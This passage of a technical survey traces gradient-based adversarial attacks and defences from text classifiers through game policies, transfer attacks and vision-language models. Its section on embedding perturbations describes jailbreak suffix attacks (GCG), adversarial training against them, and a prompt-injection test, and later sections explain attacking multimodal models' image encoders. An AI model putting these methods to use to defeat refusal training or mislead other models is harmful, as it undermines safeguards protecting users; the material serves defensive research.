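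The Euclidean step also moves a word's embedding further when the loss is more sensitive to it. Suppose a text has four words, and the gradient has length 1 at the first and 0.1 at each of the others. With ε = 5, the first word's embedding moves by 4.93 and the others by 0.49 each. A sign step would generally move all four embeddings equally far.

Miyato and colleagues used an ε of 5 when they compared the learning curves of their methods on film reviews, which averaged 239 words, with 256 numbers per word. Normalisation gives each number a variance of about 1, so a typical input vector has a length of about √(239 × 256), or 247, and a perturbation of length 5 is only about 2% of that.

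They also tested virtual adversarial training, which needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that changes the network's predicted probabilities most, and trains the network to keep those probabilities the same. At the clean embeddings this change is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too. The method therefore computes the gradient after a small random displacement. The table gives test error rates.

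| Texts | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec product reviews | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 news topics | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes snippets | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia categories | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not given |

On IMDB, adversarial training increased the number of correctly classified test reviews by about 295 out of 25,000. Random noise on the same labelled reviews reduced the error rate only to 7.20%, so the direction of the perturbation mattered, as it had on MNIST in 2014. The comparison is less one-sided for virtual adversarial training, because random noise on both labelled and unlabelled reviews reduced the error rate to 6.78%. Virtual adversarial training did worse than the baseline on Rotten Tomatoes, which had fewer than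 10,000 labelled snippets and nearly eight million unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the unlabelled part of the loss had outweighed the labelled part.

The training also changed the word embeddings. The network started from a language model, which gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts. In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", but after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. When words with opposite meanings have similar embeddings, a small perturbation can nearly turn one into the other, so the adversarial loss pushes them apart.

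### Using the gradient to choose a real word

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) attacked a similar film-review classifier by replacing words. The algorithm takes a word from the review and computes how the classifier's output changes with each coordinate of that word's embedding. As in FGSM, the signs of these derivatives show which way to move each coordinate to push the classifier towards an error. The algorithm then replaces the word with the dictionary word whose embedding differs from the original's in the directions that best match those signs, and repeats this with other words until the label changes.

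The attack changed the label of every review after replacing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06. However, these reviews came from the training set, and the classifier was weak, with 100% accuracy on training reviews but 78.21% on new ones. The altered text often wasn't grammatical English. To make the classifier misclassify "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the algorithm replaced "I" with "Excellent". Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to later work.

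Matching signs has another weakness. In the four-word vocabulary, the harmful signs are (−, +). The swap from "good" to "fine" matches both, while the swap to "awful" matches only one. The algorithm would therefore choose "fine", although the estimated rise in loss for "awful" is almost four times as large. FGSM can ignore the size of each derivative because the attacker can move every coordinate by exactly ε, but with real words, the vocabulary determines how far each coordinate moves.

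Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, ranked the swaps by the estimated rise in loss instead. They computed the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of the one-hot vector. For a network with an ordinary embedding layer, the entry for token b has the derivative g·v_b, where v_b is the token's embedding, so replacing token a with token b changes the loss by about

g·v_b − g·v_a = g·(v_b − v_a)

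which is the last column of the table. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap at every position in the text. Testing the swaps individually would take nearly 14,000 forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

The estimate is less reliable than it would be for a small step because the loss may curve a great deal over the distance between two words. In the example, "awful" is about 2.06 from "good", more than twenty times the ε of 0.1. HotFlip partly makes up for the unreliability by computing a new gradient after each change and keeping the ten most promising altered texts at every stage.

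The main experiments attacked a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time and sorts them into four topics. HotFlip could change up to 10% of an article's characters, but no change could produce a word in the vocabulary. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong topic. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news to science and technology. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

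Replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have the same part of speech and embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Without such rules, an attack could change "good" to "bad", and the classifier would be right to change its answer. In the four-word example, the rules exclude "awful" and leave "fine" as the best swap. Under these rules, HotFlip fooled a sentiment classifier by replacing one or two words in only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

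The group also compared training on real character swaps with the embedding method of Miyato and colleagues, adapted to characters. To make the swaps faster, they computed one gradient per training text and made all the best swaps at once, which is probably the closest equivalent of FGSM for text.

| Training | Error on clean articles | Success rate of HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
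| Perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip character swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Embedding training gave some protection against an attack that swapped real characters, a benefit its inventors had not claimed. Training on HotFlip swaps gave more protection, but the test favoured it by using the same kind of swap. The attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time against the model trained this way. As with one-step training on images, the test attack was stronger than the one used in training.

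### Fine-tuning language models

By 2019, most text classifiers started from a large pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which researchers then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a particular task. The training set for a task can be small, as with RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples for determining whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers began using adversarial training on embeddings to prevent overfitting on such tasks.

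*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) takes several (K) gradient steps on the embeddings for each batch. Each backward pass that computes the input gradient can also compute the weight gradients with little extra computation, so FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all K steps and then updates the weights once. This takes about K times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of seven-model RoBERTa-large ensembles from 88.5 to 88.8. Gains on individual tasks were sometimes larger. With three steps, RoBERTa-large's median accuracy on RTE rose from 85.61% to 88.13%, but the standard deviations across five runs were 1.67 and 1.21 points, so chance could explain part of the difference.

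Unlike Miyato and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues did not normalise the embeddings. In principle, the model could have weakened the perturbation's effect by enlarging them, but this is less likely in fine-tuning, which is short and starts from embeddings that already work.

The researchers also used a 2,000-step PGD attack to measure how much the loss could rise within a small region around the embeddings of development examples. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the median largest rise was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00014 after FreeLB. After standard PGD training it was 0.0128, about twenty times the figure for ordinary fine-tuning. FreeLB also had the smallest rise on the other two tasks they tested.

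The improvement in clean accuracy is surprising because adversarial training had reduced the clean accuracy of image classifiers, by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet according to Zhu and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is how ε was chosen. In image work, ε represents how much an attacker may change the input. Miyato and colleagues instead chose the ε that gave the best accuracy on held-out text, which would have ruled out values that harmed accuracy.

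*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) stays closer to FGSM. It adds a penalty on how much the model's predictions change when the embeddings move within a small max-norm box, with ε = 0.00001. Its algorithm starts from random noise of about that size, takes one gradient step and clips the result to the box. The step is the gradient divided by its largest entry and multiplied by 0.001, rather than the gradient's sign. Since that step is a hundred times ε, clipping sends nearly every coordinate to the edge of the box, except those whose gradient is less than a few percent of the largest. This makes the method practically FGSM with a random start.

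SMART also includes a proximal method, which discourages the model's predictions from changing too much between weight updates. Jiang and colleagues tested each part separately on BERT-base. The table gives percentage accuracy on development data.

| Fine-tuning | RTE | MNLI | QNLI | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Proximal method only | 70.8 | 84.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
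| Adversarial penalty only | 71.2 | 85.4 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Both | 71.2 | 85.6 | 91.7 | 93.0 |

The most impressive gain, on RTE, is the least informative about gradient steps, because either part alone produced nearly all of it. This suggests that the gain came mainly from reducing BERT's overfitting to the 2,500 training examples. Training on several tasks together raised RTE accuracy further, to 79.1%, without an adversarial penalty. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 training examples, the penalty produced most of the improvement, but the whole improvement was only about one percentage point.

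### Embedding perturbations as a defence

Miyato and colleagues had set aside the question of whether training on embeddings that match no word protects a model against changes to actual text. The question came up again with large language models, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this refusal. One well-known attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a suffix of tokens to the request and uses gradients to choose them, much as HotFlip does. Finding one suffix can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, so using GCG in training requires a great deal of computation.

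Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the harmful request. Each step uses the sign of the gradient, as in the basic iterative method, but the perturbation to each token is limited in Euclidean norm. The attack targets a particular harmful answer. Training then makes the model more likely to refuse under the perturbation and less likely to give the harmful answer. The main version of the method, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations, because a model could otherwise do well by refusing everything.

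R2D2, an earlier training method based on GCG, needed about 128.5 times as much compute for each adversarial example and 299 times as much for the whole training. The group trained five models with two to seven billion parameters. They report that the models became much more robust to GCG and to two attacks that produce more natural prompts, in some cases resisting every attempt. R2D2's model often refused harmless requests, and the new models did so much less. The attack tests used only 40 harmful requests, so a model that resisted every attack could still have a true failure rate of around 7%.

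This protection requires the model to generalise from small changes in the embeddings to large changes in the text. Xhonneux and colleagues limited the perturbation of each token to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. If two unrelated tokens have perpendicular embeddings of average length, they are 1.41 average lengths apart, or 14 to 28 times the limit. The training perturbations therefore don't reach other words, and they never add a suffix.

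Fu and Wang (2026) offer a theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper bound on the model's error when an attacker alters the last few examples, and showed that allowing larger embedding perturbations during training lowers this bound.

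The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. If the largest is 4, an input change of length 1 can become an embedding change of length 4, so training against embedding changes of a given length covers only input changes a quarter as long. Fu and Wang found that very small singular values are harmful too, and added a penalty that keeps the values similar. In experiments on six language models and six jailbreak attacks, adding the penalty balanced robustness and usefulness better than CAT did. The theory assumes inputs can change by any amount, so it doesn't account for the gaps between words.

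Other methods combine perturbed embeddings with real text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, MixAT, which adds some token-level attacks to the training and takes about as long to run as CAT.

Training with perturbed embeddings did not help in a recent test on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model has to process. *SecPO* (2026) added ten extra embeddings to each training example, starting from common words such as "the" and "of", and changed them with gradient steps. Across six configurations that varied where these embeddings went and how many steps the attack took, injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after the same training with fixed, ordinary text. The test covers one model with eight billion parameters and one training objective, and 1.8% left little room for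 improvement, but it shows that embedding attacks that take little compute are not always a good substitute for text.

### Game-playing policies, sound, graphs and recommendations

FGSM needs only one adjustment to attack a program that plays video games, which is a substitute for the correct label. The program's policy is a network that takes the last few screen images and chooses an action, and no action is labelled correct. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) assumed that the policy's preferred action was correct and used FGSM to make it less likely. They attacked policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms.

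The adjustment concerns DQN, an algorithm that uses a network to estimate the future reward of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change in the image almost never changes that choice, so the gradient of the loss is zero nearly everywhere. The group used a softmax to turn the estimates into probabilities when computing the attack, but left the policy itself unchanged during play.

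In many cases, changing each pixel by ε = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by at least half. That is about a quarter of a grey level, so saving the altered image in 8-bit form would erase the perturbation. An attacker would need a lot of access to the program, enough to change the numbers after it had converted the screen image. Still, the result shows how small a perturbation can be enough when errors accumulate over a game. Kos (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently reported that very small FGSM perturbations fool policies trained to play Pong.

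Huang and colleagues found that the L1 version of the attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, did the most damage at the same ε. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one. Part of this advantage comes from the L1 limit being looser than the max-norm limit. They allowed a total change of ε times the number of pixel values, which permits every perturbation that the max-norm limit does, and more. At ε = 0.001, this is enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 values from black to white.

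Perturbations also transferred between policies, even though each policy had learned from a different series of games. They did less damage when the source policy was trained with a different algorithm, but in most games they still lowered the score substantially.

The same formula also applies to sound, since a recording is a list of air-pressure values. Ten seconds at 16,000 values per second is 160,000 numbers, slightly more than in a 224 × 224 colour image. The attacker computes the loss for a whole transcript instead of a single label. Many speech recognisers first convert the recording to a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. A perturbed spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound, much as a perturbed embedding may not correspond to a word. The attacker can avoid this by continuing backpropagation to the recording and perturbing that instead.

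In a graph, such as a social network, a connection either exists or doesn't. An attacker can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each possible connection, but can only add missing connections or remove existing ones, so a positive derivative is useful only if the connection is missing, and a negative one only if it exists. The attacker picks the allowed change with the largest estimated effect, as HotFlip does with characters. If the members of the network also have numerical attributes, FGSM can change those directly.

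Recommender systems usually give every user and every product an embedding and rank products by their dot product with the user's embedding. Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 2), and two films have (1, 1) and (2, 0), so the films score 3 and 2. The gap between the scores is the dot product of the user's embedding with (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1), which has length 1.41. Moving the user's embedding a Euclidean distance ε in the opposite direction to this difference narrows the gap by 1.41ε, so any ε above 0.71 reverses the ranking. As with text, outsiders can't enter an embedding directly, so these perturbations are mainly useful for training.

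## From 2017: changing the step so that it transfers better

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that iterative attacks fooled the source network more often than FGSM did, but that their perturbations transferred less well at the same ε. An attacker without access to the target model seemed to face a choice between an attack that was stronger on the source network and one that transferred better.

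In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues explained this by comparing an attack to training a model. The source model corresponds to the training data and the receiving model to the test data. FGSM underfits because it uses a single gradient for the whole step, even though the loss isn't linear over that distance. Plain iteration can overfit because it follows each new gradient greedily and may end on a small local peak of the source model's loss that other models don't share. When the group raised the number of steps from 1 to 10 at a fixed ε, plain iteration's success rate on other networks gradually fell.

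### Momentum FGSM

The remedy also came from training. Momentum is a technique that moves a network's weights along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone, which helps to carry them past small bumps in the loss. Momentum FGSM does the same with an image. It starts from the clean image and g₀ = 0, and each of its T steps computes

gₖ₊₁ = μ·gₖ + ∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)‖₁

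xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (ε/T)·sign(gₖ₊₁)

The group had noticed that the size of the gradients varied between steps, so they divided each gradient by its L1 norm to put them all on the same scale. The decay factor μ controls how much past gradients count. With μ = 0 the method is plain iteration. Transfer was best near μ = 1, the value at which all past gradients count equally. T steps of ε/T can't add up to more than ε, so the attacker only has to clip pixels to the valid range.

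Suppose an image has three pixels, ε is 8 grey levels, T is 2 and μ is 1. Each step then changes a pixel by 4.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| First gradient divided by its L1 norm, 8 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| Change after the first step | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| Second gradient (L1 norm 1) | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Accumulated gradient | 0.3 | −0.875 | −0.175 |
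| Total change, momentum FGSM | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| Total change, plain iteration | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Total change, FGSM | +8 | −8 | +8 |

The second gradient is negative at every pixel, so plain iteration darkens all three and undoes its first step at pixels 1 and 3. Momentum FGSM keeps brightening pixel 1, where the first gradient was relatively stronger, and reverses its first step only at pixel 3. Without the division, the first gradient would outweigh the second at every pixel, and the result would be the same as FGSM's.

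The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the networks classified correctly, with ε = 16 grey levels and ten steps. The group attacked each of four ordinary networks and tested the altered images on the other three, and on three more networks trained with the ensemble method of Tramèr and colleagues. The table gives average success rates.

| Attack | Source network | Other ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
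|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.4% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Plain iteration | 99.5% | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| Momentum FGSM | 99.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% |

Momentum FGSM was as strong as plain iteration on the source network and transferred about twice as often. Its successive steps also pointed in more similar directions, which fits the idea that momentum carries the image past local peaks. But steadier steps add up to a longer perturbation, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, and longer perturbations tend to transfer better. In the three-pixel example, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 11.3 grey levels with momentum FGSM and 8 with plain iteration. Length can't be the whole explanation, because FGSM's perturbations are the longest of the three but transferred only about half as often as momentum FGSM's.

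### More source models and more versions of the image

Overfitting may also explain why Liu and colleagues' perturbations transferred better when computed against several networks at once. Extra source models help an attack much as extra training data helps a model. Dong and colleagues averaged the pre-softmax scores of three of the four ordinary networks, attacked the average and tested the perturbations on the fourth. FGSM succeeded on 36–46% of the photographs, plain iteration on 44–72% and momentum FGSM on 70–88%.

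Plain iteration beat FGSM on all four receiving networks, whereas FGSM usually does better with a single source. The overfitting explanation predicts this, because a peak that appears in the average of three networks is less likely to be specific to one of them. The result also means that the 2016 finding about iterative attacks depended on using one source model.

Input transformations give some of the same benefit with a single source network. The attacker computes gradients on randomly shifted, resized or rotated copies of the image and averages them. A perturbation that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the source network's filters will fail on most of the copies, so the average favours changes that still work after small shifts. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025)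 also lists padding the image and mixing in other images among these methods.

Other methods average the gradients at several copies of the current image, each with different small random noise added. The earlier one-pixel example of gradient masking shows how this can help. The slope of M there was −0.2 within one grey level of the clean image and 0.2 everywhere else, so its average over all points within four grey levels is 0.1, which has the correct sign. These methods aim for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high all around the altered image, so that small differences between the source and receiving models matter less.

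Niu and colleagues argue that purely random sampling makes the averaged gradient unsteady, so the attack finds a flat region but not one where the loss is very high. In their method, the distance to each new sample is random, but its direction comes from the sign of the gradient at the previous sample. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) describes an older variant that adds Nesterov momentum. It computes each gradient a little further along the accumulated direction, which detects a change in slope earlier.

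### The 2017 competition

Momentum, ensembles and transformations became established through a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a major machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Participants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new images that fitted ImageNet's labels. The attacks could not query the defences. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers chose ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 grey levels and allowed 500 seconds for processing. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

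Dong's team won both attack tracks by using momentum. Their untargeted attack averaged eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and took ten steps against that average. It made the defences misclassify 78.2% of the images. The organisers' FGSM baseline scored 34.6% and placed 44th. These scores include any images that a defence would have misclassified without an attack.

The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, scored 77.7% without momentum. He repeated the FGSM step against several networks and averaged gradients over random perspective changes to the image. His attack fooled the most resistant defence on 34.1% of the images, compared with 13.6% for the winner's. This suggests that combining several source networks with some protection against overfitting mattered more than momentum.

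Targeted attacks were much harder to transfer. The winning score was 40.2%, compared with 20.0% for a 20-step baseline. Dong's team observed no transfer of targeted examples to unknown networks, so they attacked widely used public ones, and their score probably came largely from defences built on those networks. Huang dropped the image transformations from his targeted attack because they severely reduced its success even on the source networks.

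In its experiments, the third-placed targeted team found that averaging the source networks' losses worked better than averaging their probabilities. Suppose three networks give the target label probabilities of 0.9, 0.001 and 0.001. The average probability is about 0.30, which corresponds to a loss of 1.2, so the attack looks nearly finished although it still fails on two of the networks. The average of the three losses is 4.6, and nearly all of it comes from those two networks. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues had compared both methods with averaging the scores, and averaging the scores worked best.

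### The case for and against the sign

Each step of momentum FGSM takes the sign of the accumulated gradient, which discards the sizes of its components. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes the sign as one way of scaling the gradient, and as the only difference between FGSM or its iterative form and an ordinary gradient method. This raises the question of whether another scaling would transfer better.

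Whether a sign step or a step along the source model's weights transfers better depends on which norm limits the perturbation. In the earlier four-pixel example, a sign step with ε = 0.2 shifted the receiving model's score by 0.6. A step along the weights, scaled so that no pixel changes by more than 0.2, shifts it by only 0.45. If that step instead has the same Euclidean length as the sign step, it shifts the score by 0.66 but changes the first pixel by 0.29.

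Dong and colleagues' results show the same thing on a much larger scale. In two of their experiments, they attacked six networks together and tested the resulting images on a seventh, which had been adversarially trained. FGSM with ε = 16 succeeded on 6–15% of the photographs. The fast gradient method, with a limit equal to the Euclidean length of a full FGSM step, succeeded on 32–38%. Spreading the change evenly therefore seems to waste much of it on pixels that hardly matter to the receiving network. But the comparison isn't fair under a max-norm limit, because the fast gradient method may change some pixels by far more than 16 grey levels.

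Under the max norm, using the gradient's sign changes each pixel by the full amount allowed. In their account of the competition, Kurakin and colleagues point out the further practical advantage that the image moves just as far when the gradient is tiny, whereas an unscaled gradient step would barely change it.

Dong's team used a compromise in their targeted attack. They divided each gradient by its standard deviation, accumulated the results, rounded each entry to the nearest whole number and limited it to between −2 and 2. Each pixel could move by zero, one or two units in either direction, depending on the size of its accumulated gradient. If the entries of the first gradient were normally distributed around zero, about 38% of them would round to zero, leaving those pixels unchanged.

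### Gradient alignment

These methods improve transfer without predicting which models will be easy to fool. For that, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended the earlier formula for two linear models to any pair of models with gradients. A fast gradient step computed on the source model raises the receiving model's loss by about

ε · ‖∇ₓJ‖₂ · cos θ

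where the receiving model's own input gradient, ∇ₓJ, replaces its weights and θ is now the angle between the two models' gradients. The length of ∇ₓJ depends only on the receiving model and caps the damage from any source. The cosine depends on the pair, and is the share of the white-box damage that a borrowed step achieves.

They added a third measure, the variance of the source model's loss at a given point when the model is retrained on different samples of the same data. High variance means that the peaks in the loss are partly accidents of the sample, so an attack that climbs them may not transfer. Models that are free to fit their training data closely tend to have higher variance. The group called this freedom "complexity" and reduced it mainly through stronger regularisation.

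They tested this explanation on MNIST 8s and 9s with several learning algorithms, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. For each algorithm, they trained a more complex and a less complex version. They trained the source and receiving models on separate sets of 5,900 digits and repeated everything ten times. The attack was iterative, with a limit of up to 5 on the Euclidean size of the change to each image.

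The results mostly agreed with the formula. Within each algorithm, simpler receiving models had smaller input gradients and were harder to fool, and simpler source models produced examples that transferred better. The advantage of simple sources largely remained when the group trained them on only a fifth of the data. The cosine between two models' gradients correlated significantly with the fraction of the white-box error rate that a transferred attack achieved. A second test, on Android malware, largely confirmed these findings.

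However, gradient length is a useful guide only among models that use the same algorithm. One version of logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no useful gradients, yet small changes to the digits fooled them easily. One tree labelled a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attacker also can't compute the cosine in advance, because that requires the receiving model's gradient. The practical advice is therefore to use a strongly regularised source.

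The account is harder to apply to large image networks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks are nearly perpendicular, which would imply very little transfer if the loss were linear. But perturbations of 16 grey levels do transfer between such networks, so the formula probably explains differences between small models better than it explains the transfer of large perturbations on ImageNet.

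### Robust networks as source models

If smoother models make better sources, adversarially trained networks should be good ones. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this in *Defense That Attacks*, using ordinary and adversarially trained versions of several ImageNet networks. They made adversarial examples on four small networks and tried them on eight larger ones. The attack used ε = 16 and combined momentum with gradients averaged over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness. The table gives the receiving networks' average accuracy on 2,000 altered images, so lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

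| Source networks | Ordinary receiving networks | Adversarially trained receiving networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks from adversarially trained sources were more effective in both columns, by about 6 percentage points against ordinary networks and 35 against adversarially trained ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to similar robust features, which gives them a common weakness. The pattern also held for transfer between convolutional networks and transformers, in both directions. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images too.

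This result seems to contradict one from 2017, in which examples made on an adversarially trained Inception v3 were weaker against another network than examples made on the ordinary version. But one-step training had masked that network's gradients, whereas Awad and colleagues used the "free" method, which produces networks that resist iterative attacks. Whether a defended network is a good source therefore seems to depend on whether training made its loss smoother or only hid the harmful directions. Awad and colleagues' result also means that a developer who publishes a robust network may be helping attackers fool other robust networks.

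### Transfer depends on the pair

An average transfer rate can hide large differences between pairs of models. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) studied 60 detectors that classify a picture of a face as authentic or manipulated. They used one detector for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images, which gave 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors.

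For each detector, the group altered 2,000 manipulated images, with ε = 8/255, so that the detector would accept them as authentic. They used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack that averages its objective over small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and noise. Both fooled the source detector almost every time. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded on an average of 7.2% of the images and the second attack on 19.5%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when two detectors shared a given property, with their other measured properties held fixed.

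| What the detectors share | AutoAttack | Attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The best source for an attack depends on both the attack and the receiving model. Sharing a design mattered most under AutoAttack, while pretraining and training images mattered more under the attack with transformations. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity, but they did not compare the detectors' gradients. They also trained each detector only once, so some of the differences between pairs may come from chance in training.

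A detector can be vulnerable even when the average is low. For each receiving detector, the group collected the perturbations from all sources that had a different design and had not been trained on its full set of manipulated images. On average, 64.5% of the images had at least one perturbation that worked. An attacker would need feedback from the receiving detector to know which one to use, so 64.5% is an upper limit for that pool of sources.

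Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, recommend that companies test a model with perturbations from both similar and dissimilar source models. They would judge similarity by comparing the networks' internal activations on the same inputs. The deepfake results support using varied sources, but also suggest that a single measure of similarity may not suit every attack.

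### Whether plain FGSM is still competitive

Plain FGSM is no longer a competitive transfer attack if only success rate matters. By 2017, momentum FGSM had nearly twice the transfer rate of plain FGSM at the same ε and on the same photographs. Newer methods, such as that of Niu and colleagues, start from momentum FGSM.

FGSM's old advantage over plain iteration also depends on how one matches the size of the attacks' perturbations, as Liu and colleagues' experiments had already suggested. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) gave all their attacks on CIFAR-10 a root-mean-square change of about 25 grey levels instead of a common ε. With ten steps, ordinary PGD fooled a separate GoogLeNet 93% of the time when computed on a ResNet and 91% when computed on a DenseNet. An attack computed on both together reached 96%. These rates are high partly because the perturbation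 is large.

FGSM's main remaining advantage is speed. In the 2017 competition, the FGSM baseline took a median of 17 seconds per 100 images, while the winning attack took 423. But the fourth-placed attack scored 76.9% in 76 seconds, so a modest increase in computing time could more than double FGSM's score. Methods that sample nearby points need more computation, since ten steps with 20 samples each require 200 gradients per image.

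## From 2020: image-text encoders and multimodal language models

Many newer image models have no fixed list of labels. An image-text encoder such as CLIP compares a picture with any phrase the user supplies, and a multimodal language model answers questions about a picture in full sentences. An attacker who has the model's parameters can still backpropagate to the pixels, but has to choose a different loss, because there may be no single correct label to make less probable.

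### Classification by similarity

An image-text encoder consists of two networks. The image encoder, f, turns a picture into an embedding, and the text encoder, g, turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. Training on a large number of captioned pictures makes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

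To classify a photograph, a user writes one phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. Suppose the phrases have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the photograph has (0.8, 0.6). The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the answer is "dog". The gap between the similarities is the dot product of the photograph's embedding with (1, −1). The phrase embeddings therefore act as the weights of a linear classifier whose input is the image embedding. An FGSM attacker backpropagates this gap to the pixels and changes each pixel in the direction that narrows the gap.

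### From the image encoder to the language model

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual parts of a multimodal language model. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings, typically one per patch. A projection module converts these to the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The language model receives them together with the embeddings of the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time. LLaVA, an open model that researchers often use for experiments, connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model in this way.

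An attacker can easily perturb image embeddings through the model's input, which is harder to do with word embeddings. Making a pixel slightly brighter changes the image embedding slightly, and the language model can process the new embedding even though it matches no word.

The image encoder is often a small part of the whole model. It has between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four open models that Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. Attacking only the encoder therefore takes much less computation. On one of the four, Qwen2.5-VL, they needed about 100 seconds per image with the encoder alone, but had not succeeded with the full model after more than 20 minutes.

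### Losses for a gradient step

The most direct loss measures how improbable the model finds a correct caption or answer. If the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

−Σ ln P(yₜ)

where each probability depends on the picture, the question and the earlier tokens. This is the ordinary classification loss added up over the tokens. If a model gives the three words of "a brown dog" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. An untargeted attack raises this loss. A targeted attack computes it for a text of the attacker's choice and lowers it.

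However, a picture has many correct captions. An attack could make "a brown dog" very improbable, but the model might still write "a dog with brown fur", which is also correct. A strong test therefore has to use several correct captions.

Other losses use only the image encoder. An untargeted attack can push the image's embedding away from where it started by raising

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

and a targeted attack can pull it towards another embedding, h, by lowering

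‖f(x + η) − h‖²

or by raising the similarity between f(x + η) and h. The target h can be the embedding of a phrase or of another picture.

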